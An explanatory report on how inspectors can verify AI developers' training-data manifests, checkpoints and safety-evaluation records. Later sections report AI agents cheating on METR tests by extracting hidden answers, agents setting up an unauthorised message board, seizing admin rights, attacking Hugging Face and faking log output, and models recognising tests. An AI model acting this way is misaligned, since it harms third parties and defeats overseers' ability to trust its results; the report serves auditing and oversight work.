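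A legal settlement can require a developer to delete data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the downloaded files unless it had a duty to preserve them for other cases. A developer in this position could keep the titles and file hashes after deleting the text. Anyone with an identical copy of a file could later hash it and show that the file had been in the collection. A different edition or scan would not match, so the list of titles would still be useful for identifying the book.

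If developers gave dataset details only to governments, as Belfield suggests, they would be less exposed to such lawsuits, but a court could still order them to produce the same manifest.

### Testing for a text in the finished model

If the training data is gone or the developer refuses access to it, an inspector can look for traces of it in the model. A membership-inference test tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts each token of the text and compares the result with its performance on similar texts it was not trained on. Unusually good prediction suggests that the text was in the training data. To run this test, the inspector needs either the model's parameters or an interface that reports the probability the model assigns to each token.

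Membership inference attacks work poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested several on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and most barely outperformed guessing. A large model is typically trained on each text only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so one text changes it very little. Texts also overlap, so a model may predict a news article well without having trained on it, because its training data included other reports that quote the same speech.

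Duan and colleagues also explained why some earlier tests had seemed to succeed. Researchers had compared texts from the training data with texts from after the model's release, so the tests had partly detected the difference in date. An inspector could make the same mistake by comparing a newspaper's archive with last week's edition.

More computation improves membership inference only to a point. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models, some with and some without each text, to learn how including the text changed a model. In practical settings, their test still ranked a text from the training data above an unseen one less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training reference models of commercial size would cost far more than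 any inspector could afford.

Weak evidence becomes more useful when an inspector combines results from many texts. Suppose a test compares pairs of texts, one from the training data and one not, and correctly picks the training text 55 per cent of the time. With 20 pairs, the inspector would expect 11 correct answers instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs, the expected score is 550 instead of 500. If the pairs are independent, chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in a thousand attempts.

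Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *LLM Dataset Inference* by combining several membership tests over a whole dataset. Their method correctly distinguished training data from unseen data across parts of the Pile, a public text collection, with no false positives. However, they accepted results that chance would produce up to one time in ten, which is too lenient for a regulator accusing a company of lying. The method also needs unseen texts of exactly the same kind as the suspected training data. An author might have unpublished drafts to use, but a newspaper has few finished articles that it never printed.

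### Estimating the mix from the tokeniser

An inspector can sometimes estimate the proportions of the data without running the model. Most language models use a tokeniser, a program that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. A common method of building one starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The tokeniser's file lists these merges in order, and the order depends on the text the developer used to build the tokeniser.

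Take an invented mix of English and code. In every 1,000 pairs, "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in code, while two spaces in a row occur 4 times in English and 50 times in code. If the tokeniser merged the two spaces first, they must have been more frequent in the mix as a whole. With *c* as the share of code:

50*c* + 4(1 − *c*) > 5*c* + 30(1 − *c*)

*c* > 26 ÷ 71, or about 37 per cent

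Each later merge adds another inequality, and thousands of them leave only a narrow range of possible mixes. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Data Mixture Inference* and accurately recovered the proportions for tokenisers whose data they knew. They then applied it to commercial tokenisers, and estimated that 39 per cent of the data for GPT-4o's tokeniser was not in English and that about 60 per cent of the data for the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenisers of the time was code.

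The test needs only the list of merges and sample text for each category. But it measures the data used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the data used to train the model. A developer can also reuse someone else's tokeniser. Meta built Llama 3's by extending GPT-3.5's, so most of its merges were evidence about OpenAI's data. The method is best at exposing large errors about broad categories, such as a developer's false claim to have used almost no code. Even then, the developer may have an innocent explanation.

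### Testing the order of the data

A manifest that records the order of the training data allows a much stronger test. Models tend to predict recent training text slightly better than text they were trained on earlier. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a text's position in the manifest should be unrelated to how well the model predicts it, unless the model was trained on the texts in that order. An inspector can therefore sample texts from the manifest, measure how well the model predicts each one, and check whether it predicts the later texts better.

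*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for showing that one model derives from another. The test measures whether the probabilities a model assigns to the original training data correlate with the order of that data in training. It was applied to more than 40 versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, that other developers had trained further. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one found would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million attempts. The inspector needs the ordered data and the model's token probabilities, but not its parameters.

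A regulator could use the same test to check that a manifest belongs to the model a company has released. The company would have to commit to the order before training. Otherwise it could measure the finished model's predictions, sort any collection of texts by score and present the result as the training order. The shuffling must also be random. Many developers save their best text for the end, and a model may predict that text better because it is cleaner. The regulator should therefore run the test separately within each stage of training.

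A match shows that the model descends from a run that used the listed data in the listed order, but not that the list is complete. If a developer removed every hundredth document from the manifest, the other 99 per cent would still be in the right order and the correlation would hardly change.

### Which false statements an inspector can detect

A developer that falsely denies using a large and distinctive source runs a considerable risk of being caught. If it trained on millions of articles from one newspaper, the model may reproduce some of them word for word, and an inspector can combine weak signals from thousands of others. The newspaper's server logs may show the crawler's visits. Omitting the source from the records should also leave a gap in the token totals, unless the developer has falsified those too. None of these checks is certain to work, particularly if the developer has trained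 the model not to repeat its sources, but it would be hard to remove every trace.

A small omission is usually undetectable from the model and the manifest alone. In a run of 12 trillion tokens, a dataset of 10 million tokens is less than one part in a million, far below the rounding in any token count. Even a dataset this small can matter, because the questions and answers of a well-known safety test might take up only 100,000 tokens, and a model trained on them could score misleadingly well. To find such an omission, an inspector would need the stored files, an employee who knew about it, or a method such as Proof-of-Training-Data, which also uses the run's checkpoints.

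Synthetic data makes even accurate manifests harder to interpret. Suppose a developer uses another company's model to rewrite 50,000 novels as summaries and dialogues, then trains on the results. The manifest could correctly list the source as "synthetic" and include none of the novels. A search of the training data for the original text would find little, hashes of the novels would match nothing, and a membership test on the novels would probably fail to detect them. A useful entry would therefore have to list the model that generated the text, its version, the prompts and any source documents.

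The EU template includes fields for the models that generated synthetic data. Hugging Face left one of these fields out of its SmolLM summary and put the information under the wrong heading. According to Microsoft's technical report, most of Phi-4's training data is synthetic text. Yet in the study by Blankvoort and colleagues, Phi-4's summary scored 9 per cent for transparency and zero for usefulness on synthetic and other data.

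Even full answers would let an inspector trace synthetic data only as far as the model that generated it, because the developer may know little about the data behind another company's model. Developers also collect synthetic text without knowing it, because web pages rarely state whether a person or a model wrote them. A developer that generated no synthetic data may therefore honestly answer "no" to the question about synthetic data, even though it collected some.

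## Re-running parts of a training run from saved checkpoints

An inspector who has a run's checkpoints can test the training record. The inspector resumes training from one checkpoint, using the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A match is much stronger evidence than a plausible loss curve, because retraining from the record has to reproduce billions of numbers. The inspector can do this years later, just as an inspector can test the reserve samples that drug manufacturers keep from each batch.

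Xia, Xu and Wang note in *ReplayAudit* (2026) that the checkpoint has to contain the parameters, the optimiser's state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. If the developer left out any of these, an honest run may fail the check.

### From proof of ownership to proof of training data

Jia and colleagues proposed this check, called Proof-of-Learning, in 2021 to help settle disputes over who had trained a model. Someone who stole a finished model would not have its intermediate checkpoints. As Shavit describes the procedure, the verifier checks that the starting parameters look random, selects several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. The verifier accepts the claim if each result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint. Later researchers produced logs that pass the original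 check using less computation than honest training.

Shavit's 2023 proposal adapts the idea to regulation, where the task is harder because a developer, unlike a thief, knows how the model was trained and might spend more than the original run cost to hide a violation. Shavit suggests that developers commit to the data and settings before training, and generate the starting parameters from a short number that inspectors can check. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Shavit leaves open how to make such a check efficient and provably secure.

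*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a version of this method called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer's software hashes the dataset and uses the hash to set the starting parameters and the order of the data. If a developer replaced the dataset in its records after training, the new hash would give a different order, and the saved checkpoints would not match it.

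To test whether the checkpoints fit the reported training text, the inspector can again use memorisation, Choi and colleagues' term for a model's advantage in predicting text it was recently trained on. The inspector samples a small amount of the text that the developer says it used in one segment (the training between two saved checkpoints). The model should predict this sample much better at the checkpoint after the segment than at the one before. If the developer invented the later checkpoint, this improvement should be missing.

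Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of the text from each 1,000-step segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. They found the same pattern in the Pythia models, whose developers had published the checkpoints and the exact data order. The pattern was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 70-million-parameter one, but it seemed to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

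They then falsified the GPT-2 records in several ways. When they joined the records of two runs, the parameters jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the text from before it. Invented checkpoints lacked the usual memorisation pattern. The test could also distinguish an accurately reported segment from one where training had left out as little as 5 per cent of the declared text.

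Re-running could detect extra data, which the memorisation test could not do because an inspector cannot test a model on undisclosed text. Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent undeclared computer code to one segment of GPT-2's web text. When they repeated the segment with only the declared data, the result was further from the recorded checkpoint than repeats on identical data were from one another.

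The memorisation and data-order tests are cheap. For each segment, the inspector measures predictions on 1 per cent of the text at two checkpoints, and on two comparison samples of the same size at one checkpoint each. Measuring a prediction takes about a third of the computation needed to train on the same text:

4 × 1% × 1/3 = 1.3% of the original training compute

For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 400,000 chip-hours. Each repeated segment takes about as much computation as it did the first time.

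Choi and colleagues say these methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The methods therefore cannot yet show that a developer used no copyrighted books, or that it planted no backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). They would also miss very small direct changes to the parameters, and might miss combinations of falsifications that they would catch individually.

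### How many segments to check

An inspector can afford to repeat only some of the segments. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments of equal length, of which 10 are false, and the inspector picks 50 at random:

Chance that all 50 are honest: 990/1,000 × 989/999 × ... × 941/951 = 0.597

Chance of finding at least one false segment: 1 − 0.597 = about 40 per cent

The inspector would need to check 258 segments, more than a quarter of the run, for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. That number depends heavily on how much of the record is false.

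| False segments in 1,000 | Chance that 50 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Share of training repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 258 | 26% |
| 100 | More than 99% | 29 | 3% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 5 | 0.5% |

An audit that re-runs only some segments is more likely to catch large falsehoods than small ones. A developer that invented a tenth of its run would almost certainly fail an audit of 50 segments, but one that tampered with a single segment would have a 95 per cent chance of passing. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with both Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data, because a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

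Saving checkpoints more often can reduce how much training the inspector has to repeat. If the developer divided the same run into 10,000 segments, a continuous false stretch covering 1 per cent of the run would fill about 100 of them. The inspector would need to check 294 segments for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, but each would be a tenth as long, so the share of training repeated would fall from 26 per cent to 3 per cent. The developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. If the falsehood affected only 10 of the 10,000 segments, the inspector would again have to repeat about a quarter of the run.

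This arithmetic assumes that the developer has committed to all the checkpoints before the draw and cannot predict which segments the inspector will choose, and that every false segment fails when re-run. Nguyen and colleagues tested the arithmetic on small models in *SciCheck*. They trained each model honestly up to some point, invented the rest of the record, and then re-ran ten randomly chosen segments. When a tenth of the run was invented, 31 to 49 per cent of the false records passed, compared with a predicted maximum of 35 per cent. With three-tenths invented, 2 to 4 per cent passed, and with half invented, none did.

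Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. But the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, because the verifier also trained a complete reference model to set the limits for its tests. A regulator could hardly train a complete reference model to check a frontier model.

An inspector might need fewer checks if they focus on steps where the reported loss or the size of the parameter change looks unusual. Xia and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they quadrupled the learning rate at five of 100 steps, the inspector needed 12 checks instead of 37 for a 90 per cent chance of selecting one of those steps, and the audit took about half as long. When they skipped five parameter updates instead, the reports did not look unusual. The inspector then needed 46 checks, and the audit took 38 per cent longer than with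 purely random selection.

Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers knowing where the false steps were, which a real inspector would not know. A developer could also alter the reported losses to make a false step look ordinary. An inspector should therefore choose some segments at random, even if others look more suspicious.

### Why an honest re-run can give different numbers

Two honest runs with the same data, settings and random numbers can still produce slightly different models. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits:

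(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds up

AI chips divide long sums among thousands of small processors, and different types of chip divide them differently, which slightly changes the results. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these differences accumulate. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that repeating a run on the same type of Nvidia chip could give identical results, but that repeating it on a different type produced a different model.

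An inspector with different chips therefore has to accept results that are close but not identical. Choi and colleagues calculate the error by dividing the distance between the repeated and recorded checkpoints by the average distance the parameters moved during the segment. If the parameters moved 10 units in each run and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2 per cent.

A wide tolerance can let a false record pass. In one of the *SciCheck* tests, a segment passed even though the model was trained for only 35 of the 50 recorded steps, because the error was 58 per cent and the tolerance was 65 per cent. For that type of model, an image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 5 to 84 per cent, depending on how much the verifier's own repeat runs had varied.

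### Removing the tolerance

Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance by having the developer record how its chips rounded. The developer does each calculation with more digits than the model needs, then rounds the result. This usually eliminates the difference between chips, but it fails when the exact result lies almost halfway between two rounded values. If the developer's chip calculates 2.4999 and the inspector's calculates 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records that it rounded down, and the inspector uses that record to round down too.

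The method gave exact matches for GPT-2 and a smaller image model on every pairing of three types of Nvidia chip. Compared with ordinary training, the developer's training run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues describe the software as an unoptimised prototype.

Storage would be a bigger problem for a frontier model. For GPT-2, the compressed rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step, and each step processed 512 tokens. If a large model needed the same amount of storage per token, the log for the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B would be:

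20 million bytes ÷ 512 × 15.6 trillion = about 610 petabytes

That is six times the disk storage of the supercomputer that trained Apertus, and a larger model would probably need more storage per token. Almost all of this log would be useless, because the inspector needed only about 20 recorded decisions per step. Srivastava and colleagues hope that developers will learn to predict which decisions matter, which would make the log much smaller.

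Exact matches also make it easier to locate a falsehood. In the procedure Srivastava and colleagues use, an auditor who suspects a developer repeats the whole run and hashes each checkpoint. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare the hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the first segment on which they disagree. A judge can then have only that segment repeated, without trusting either side.

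Developers and inspectors can avoid rounding logs by using the same type of chip, the same software, and settings that make the chip add numbers in a fixed order. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. The fixed order and the record-keeping slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 per cent, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. The fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, so the checkpoints were much smaller than those of a full training run.

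Xia and colleagues also planted three false reports in a 100-step run. The inspector's software selected ten steps to check and found a false report at the eighth, where the developer had reported no change in the parameters. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training, but it stopped as soon as it found the false report.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, a decentralised AI training company, went further by fixing the order of additions across different types of hardware. Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors should then all produce identical results. Gensyn used this method to train Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a single consumer device and check whether the result matches exactly.

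Donaghy and colleagues expect many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. This would avoid the weakness of sampling, which leaves some steps unchecked, but the volunteers would together have to repeat all the training. The approach also depends on Gensyn's willingness to publish everything, which developers of closed models would refuse to do.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tolerance but compares gradients, the corrections that the software calculates before it changes the parameters. Later parts of a training step can shrink a suspicious correction, so it may be easier to see in the gradients than in the finished checkpoint. Su and colleagues first measured how much gradients varied when honest runs used different chips, then treated anything outside that range as a violation.

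The method caught every falsification that Su and colleagues tried, including some designed to stay within the permitted range. It wrongly rejected at most 1.1 per cent of honest segments and added 14.3 per cent to the training compute, not counting the initial measurements. The result is encouraging, but the researchers do not claim that the method detects changes that leave the gradients within the normal range, and they exclude tampering with the optimiser's state.

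### Proofs that keep the model secret

Every method so far requires the inspector, or someone the inspector trusts, to have the checkpoints and data. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this. It is a cryptographic file that proves a developer did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers used.

Such proofs have been far too slow for whole training runs. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Proving 1.1 million steps, the number in the Apertus run, would take 46 years at that speed, even for a model that small. Other researchers have since built proofs for fine-tuning, but in June 2026 Su and colleagues still described proof systems as costly and difficult to use on large models.

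*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports much faster proofs for a narrower task. Producing one took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over 1 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The inspector could check the proof in less than half a second. The proof covers only how the finished model performs on text the inspector chooses, not how it was trained. A developer could use it to prove a test result without handing over the model, but not to confirm the data manifest or the compute figure.

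### What a frontier developer would have to provide

Re-running has mostly been tested on models far smaller than those at the frontier. Xia and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion parameters and Open-1B has 1.6 billion, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1. At that scale, the inspector would need a large computing facility. If Meta had divided the Llama 3.1 run into 1,000 segments, each would have taken about 30,800 chip-hours. With 1,024 chips of the same type running at the same efficiency, the inspector could repeat one segment in 30 hours:

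50 segments: 1.54 million chip-hours, or about nine weeks

258 segments: 7.96 million chip-hours, or more than ten months

Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the inspector's share of the work. The developer would repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints much closer together, and the inspector would then re-run one of the short stretches between them. If the developer saved 100 new checkpoints, each stretch would take the inspector's 1,024 chips about 18 minutes. The developer would still have to repeat the whole segment, and checking only one stretch would give the inspector less assurance than repeating all of them.

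The inspector would also need the developer's most valuable secrets, including the parameters, the data and the code. Shavit proposes repeating the training in a facility that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would first give the inspector only hashes of its files. It would later load the files inside the facility, where software would check them against the hashes and repeat the training. Only the verdict would leave the building. The facility would be an obvious target for spies, particularly if several developers used it.

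Silent data corruption also makes exact re-running harder in very large clusters. The developer would save a corrupted checkpoint in good faith, but a healthy chip could not reproduce it. An inspector who finds a mismatch should therefore repeat the segment and check the hardware records before accusing anyone of fraud.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check than pre-training. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to it, and Shavit sees no obvious way for a developer to commit in advance to data the model has not yet produced. Live tools add to the difficulty, because repeating a web search from training a month later might return different pages, which would lead the model to write a different answer.

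A developer could record every answer, tool response and score, and an inspector could use this log to repeat the parameter updates. This would show whether the developer had trained on the logged data, but not whether the model and its tools had produced it. Repeating only the updates could also leave most of the computation unchecked, as it would have with AlphaGo Zero. If the developer committed to each group of answers before training on it, an inspector could at least detect whether any were replaced later.

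## Checking records of safety evaluations

Re-running part of a training run can confirm how a model got its parameters, but reveals little about what the finished model can do. Developers learn that from safety evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model can break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. California's SB 53 requires a summary, but an outsider needs a much fuller record to repeat a test or to judge whether its result supports that summary. New York's repealed clause on replicable tests would have required such a record, but did not list its contents.

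### What the record of a test should contain

| Item | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint, with its hash | To know exactly which version of the model the developer tested |
| Prompts and instructions | Different wording can change what the model does |
| Tools and safeguards | A model can do more with a code editor, and less if a filter blocks some requests |
| Sampling settings | These control how random the model's answers are and how long it may work |
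| Number of attempts | More attempts give the model more chances to succeed |
| Full transcripts | These show how the model reached each result |
| Scoring rules | These determine which attempts count as successes |
| Effort spent drawing out the capability | A low score may reflect a weak model or a half-hearted test |
| List of every test run | To see whether the developer left out unwelcome results |

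The number of attempts can completely change how a result sounds. If a model completes a dangerous task in 10 per cent of attempts, then over ten attempts:

Chance of at least one success: 1 − 0.9^10 = 65 per cent

A developer could truthfully report either that the model usually fails or that it will probably succeed within ten tries. The second statement is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

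Elicitation effort, the work testers put into drawing out a model's capabilities, is the hardest item to judge. Testers can often raise a score by improving the prompts, adding tools or training the model on similar tasks. The record should list what they tried and how much staff time and computation they used, but there is no agreed standard for how much is enough. An inspector could compare this effort with what the same developer puts into the benchmarks it advertises.

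The record should also include the tasks, because some may be faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI used a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. If the estimate is right, a model that solved every task that can be solved as intended would score 60 to 70 per cent, and a higher score would suggest cheating or a scoring error. The instructions told the model that it would fail if it used any method other than the intended one, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. An outsider who had only the instructions would wrongly conclude that a pass meant the model had used the intended method.

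### Three results from one test

METR (2026) had a more serious scoring problem that June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

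METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
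| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. Three succeed without cheating, four succeed by cheating, and three fail. The success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers discard the cheating attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, tasks of this length would be beyond the horizon under the first rule and well within it under the last.

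A developer that reported "11.3 hours" would be accurately quoting the result of METR's standard method. Transformer notes that this figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Adding the interval of 5 to 40 hours would not solve the problem, because it excludes both other estimates. The interval covers statistical uncertainty under one scoring rule, but not uncertainty about which rule to use.

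METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An outsider would need the records behind OpenAI's scores as well as METR's to check that conclusion.

With the transcripts, a reader could rescore each attempt, checking whether the instructions clearly prohibited what the model did and how far it got before it cheated. They could also choose a scoring rule that fits their question. Someone worried about hacking might count extracting hidden code as a success because it took skill, while a company that wanted to give the model a month of programming work would count it as a failure.

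But transcripts cannot make up for a lack of honest attempts. After METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. Finding out whether Sol could complete those tasks honestly would require a new test with the loopholes closed.

### Reconstructing an incident from logs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's logs with the company's permission. They originally had two days on OpenAI's premises, but were invited back twice, for a total of six days between late July and mid-August.

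The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also received 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and pieced these together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They could not question the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

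METR established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also worked out the order of the main events and the agents' apparent motive, which was mainly to learn how the test scored them.

The investigators tested whether their records were complete by comparing the messages on the board with the transcripts, which should have included every message's author. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They took a random sample of messages and found 15 about the Hugging Face attack, but could trace only three to an author. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used the board.

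With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a likely author. METR concludes that agents in the set produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly more than the sample alone can prove, since 99 matches out of 100 are statistically compatible with a true share as low as about 94.6 per cent. The case is still a good example of reconciliation, without which the investigators might have based their report on less than a third of the evidence.

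METR reported several gaps in the logs. Most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because resets of the agents' software had erased it, so METR estimates it had only slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the current time. These estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

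In at least 96 transcripts, agents made the log show a false result for a command. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, although better-hidden ones might have escaped notice. Hashes and write-once storage cannot detect entries that were false when written. To catch them, a developer would need a second log of the commands that actually ran, kept on a system the agents could not reach.

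Hugging Face had its own logs, which OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions from them, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts support that date. But its logs cover only what reached its own systems, so they cannot confirm what the agents did inside OpenAI.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. It missed a lot of data while preparing one chart and described one malicious act in misleadingly mild terms. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that this method would fail catastrophically if the models really were scheming together.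 The investigators acknowledged that they might not have noticed if Sol had lied. Having another developer's model read the transcripts too would have reduced this risk.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions and a period ending on 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which METR had argued investigations of such incidents should cover, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. It also excluded later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. The logs might contain evidence on both, but the investigators had no mandate to look for it.

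### Which problems need a new test

A developer can mislead an inspector with accurate results if it chooses which ones to report. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering each of 50 hazardous questions correctly, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at a score of 25 per cent. In a single run of the test, the model has a 22 per cent chance of scoring below that limit by luck. If the developer runs the test ten times:

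Chance that at least one run scores below 25 per cent: 1 − 0.78^10 = about 92 per cent

A developer could run an evaluation ten times and report only the lowest score. If the model usually scores about 30 per cent, a new test would probably give a similar result, but that would not prove the developer had hidden anything, because the one reported run might have scored low by chance. The job logs would be better evidence, since they would show all ten runs. The developer could make this check easier by lodging a hash of its test plan, with the number of runs specified in the plan, before testing begins.

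Bad results can also go unreported because the developer never releases the model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model follows people's intentions. OpenAI disclosed this, but a law that requires a report only at release would not have forced it to. The results are still relevant because OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

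A developer might also test one checkpoint, train the model for another month and release the result. The hash in the test record would then differ from the released model's hash. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, because developers often convert a model to a less precise number format to make it cheaper to run. If the developer records how it did this, an inspector can repeat the conversion and compare the hashes again.

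Outside testers often cannot compare file hashes to confirm that the checkpoint they evaluated is the one released to the public. METR, for example, used Sol through an API, which lets a tester send prompts to a model but not hash its files. Without the files, a tester can only repeat the evaluation on the public version. A very different score would be suspicious, but a similar one would not prove that the two checkpoints were the same.

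Records are least useful when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Transcripts can reveal this if the model mentions the test in its written reasoning, as Sol did in METR's evaluation, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

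An inspector could compare the test transcripts with logs of the model's ordinary use inside the company. If the model broke rules in ordinary use but not in tests, the tests would be poor evidence of its safety. The comparison would miss dangerous behaviour that had not yet occurred in ordinary use, so the inspector would also need new tests that the model could not easily distinguish from real tasks.

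### What OpenAI proposes to record during training

Most of these tests happen once the model is nearly finished, but the Hugging Face incident involved a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before they begin reinforcement learning on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal would apply the idea to training.

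Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes much of the evidence that developers would collect:

- checks of the training data, by staff and by AI agents, for tasks that reward cheating
- results of attempts to break out of the training environment, using checkpoints from frontier runs
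- measurements of how often the model recognises tests, with limits that block further progress
- transcripts of the agents' actions, in write-once storage
- alerts from software that monitors the run for misbehaviour

Developers would also need to be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for instance to generate data for another model or to score that model's answers. Such tracing would improve the entries for synthetic text in data manifests.

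An inspector could check some of this against other records. Under the proposal, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already set itself a similar rule in August. Staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach was false. If the alert log showed an unresolved warning at 14:00 and the cluster's job log showed the same run continuing until 18:00, the developer would have broken its own rule.

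The limits on test recognition would be harder to check. A developer that had not lodged a hash of the safety case before the run could raise a limit when the model was about to exceed it. Measured test recognition could also fall because the model had stopped mentioning tests, even if it still recognised them. OpenAI's proposal addresses part of this problem by preventing automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning. A grader that penalised suspicious reasoning could train the model to hide it, which would make the transcripts much weaker evidence.

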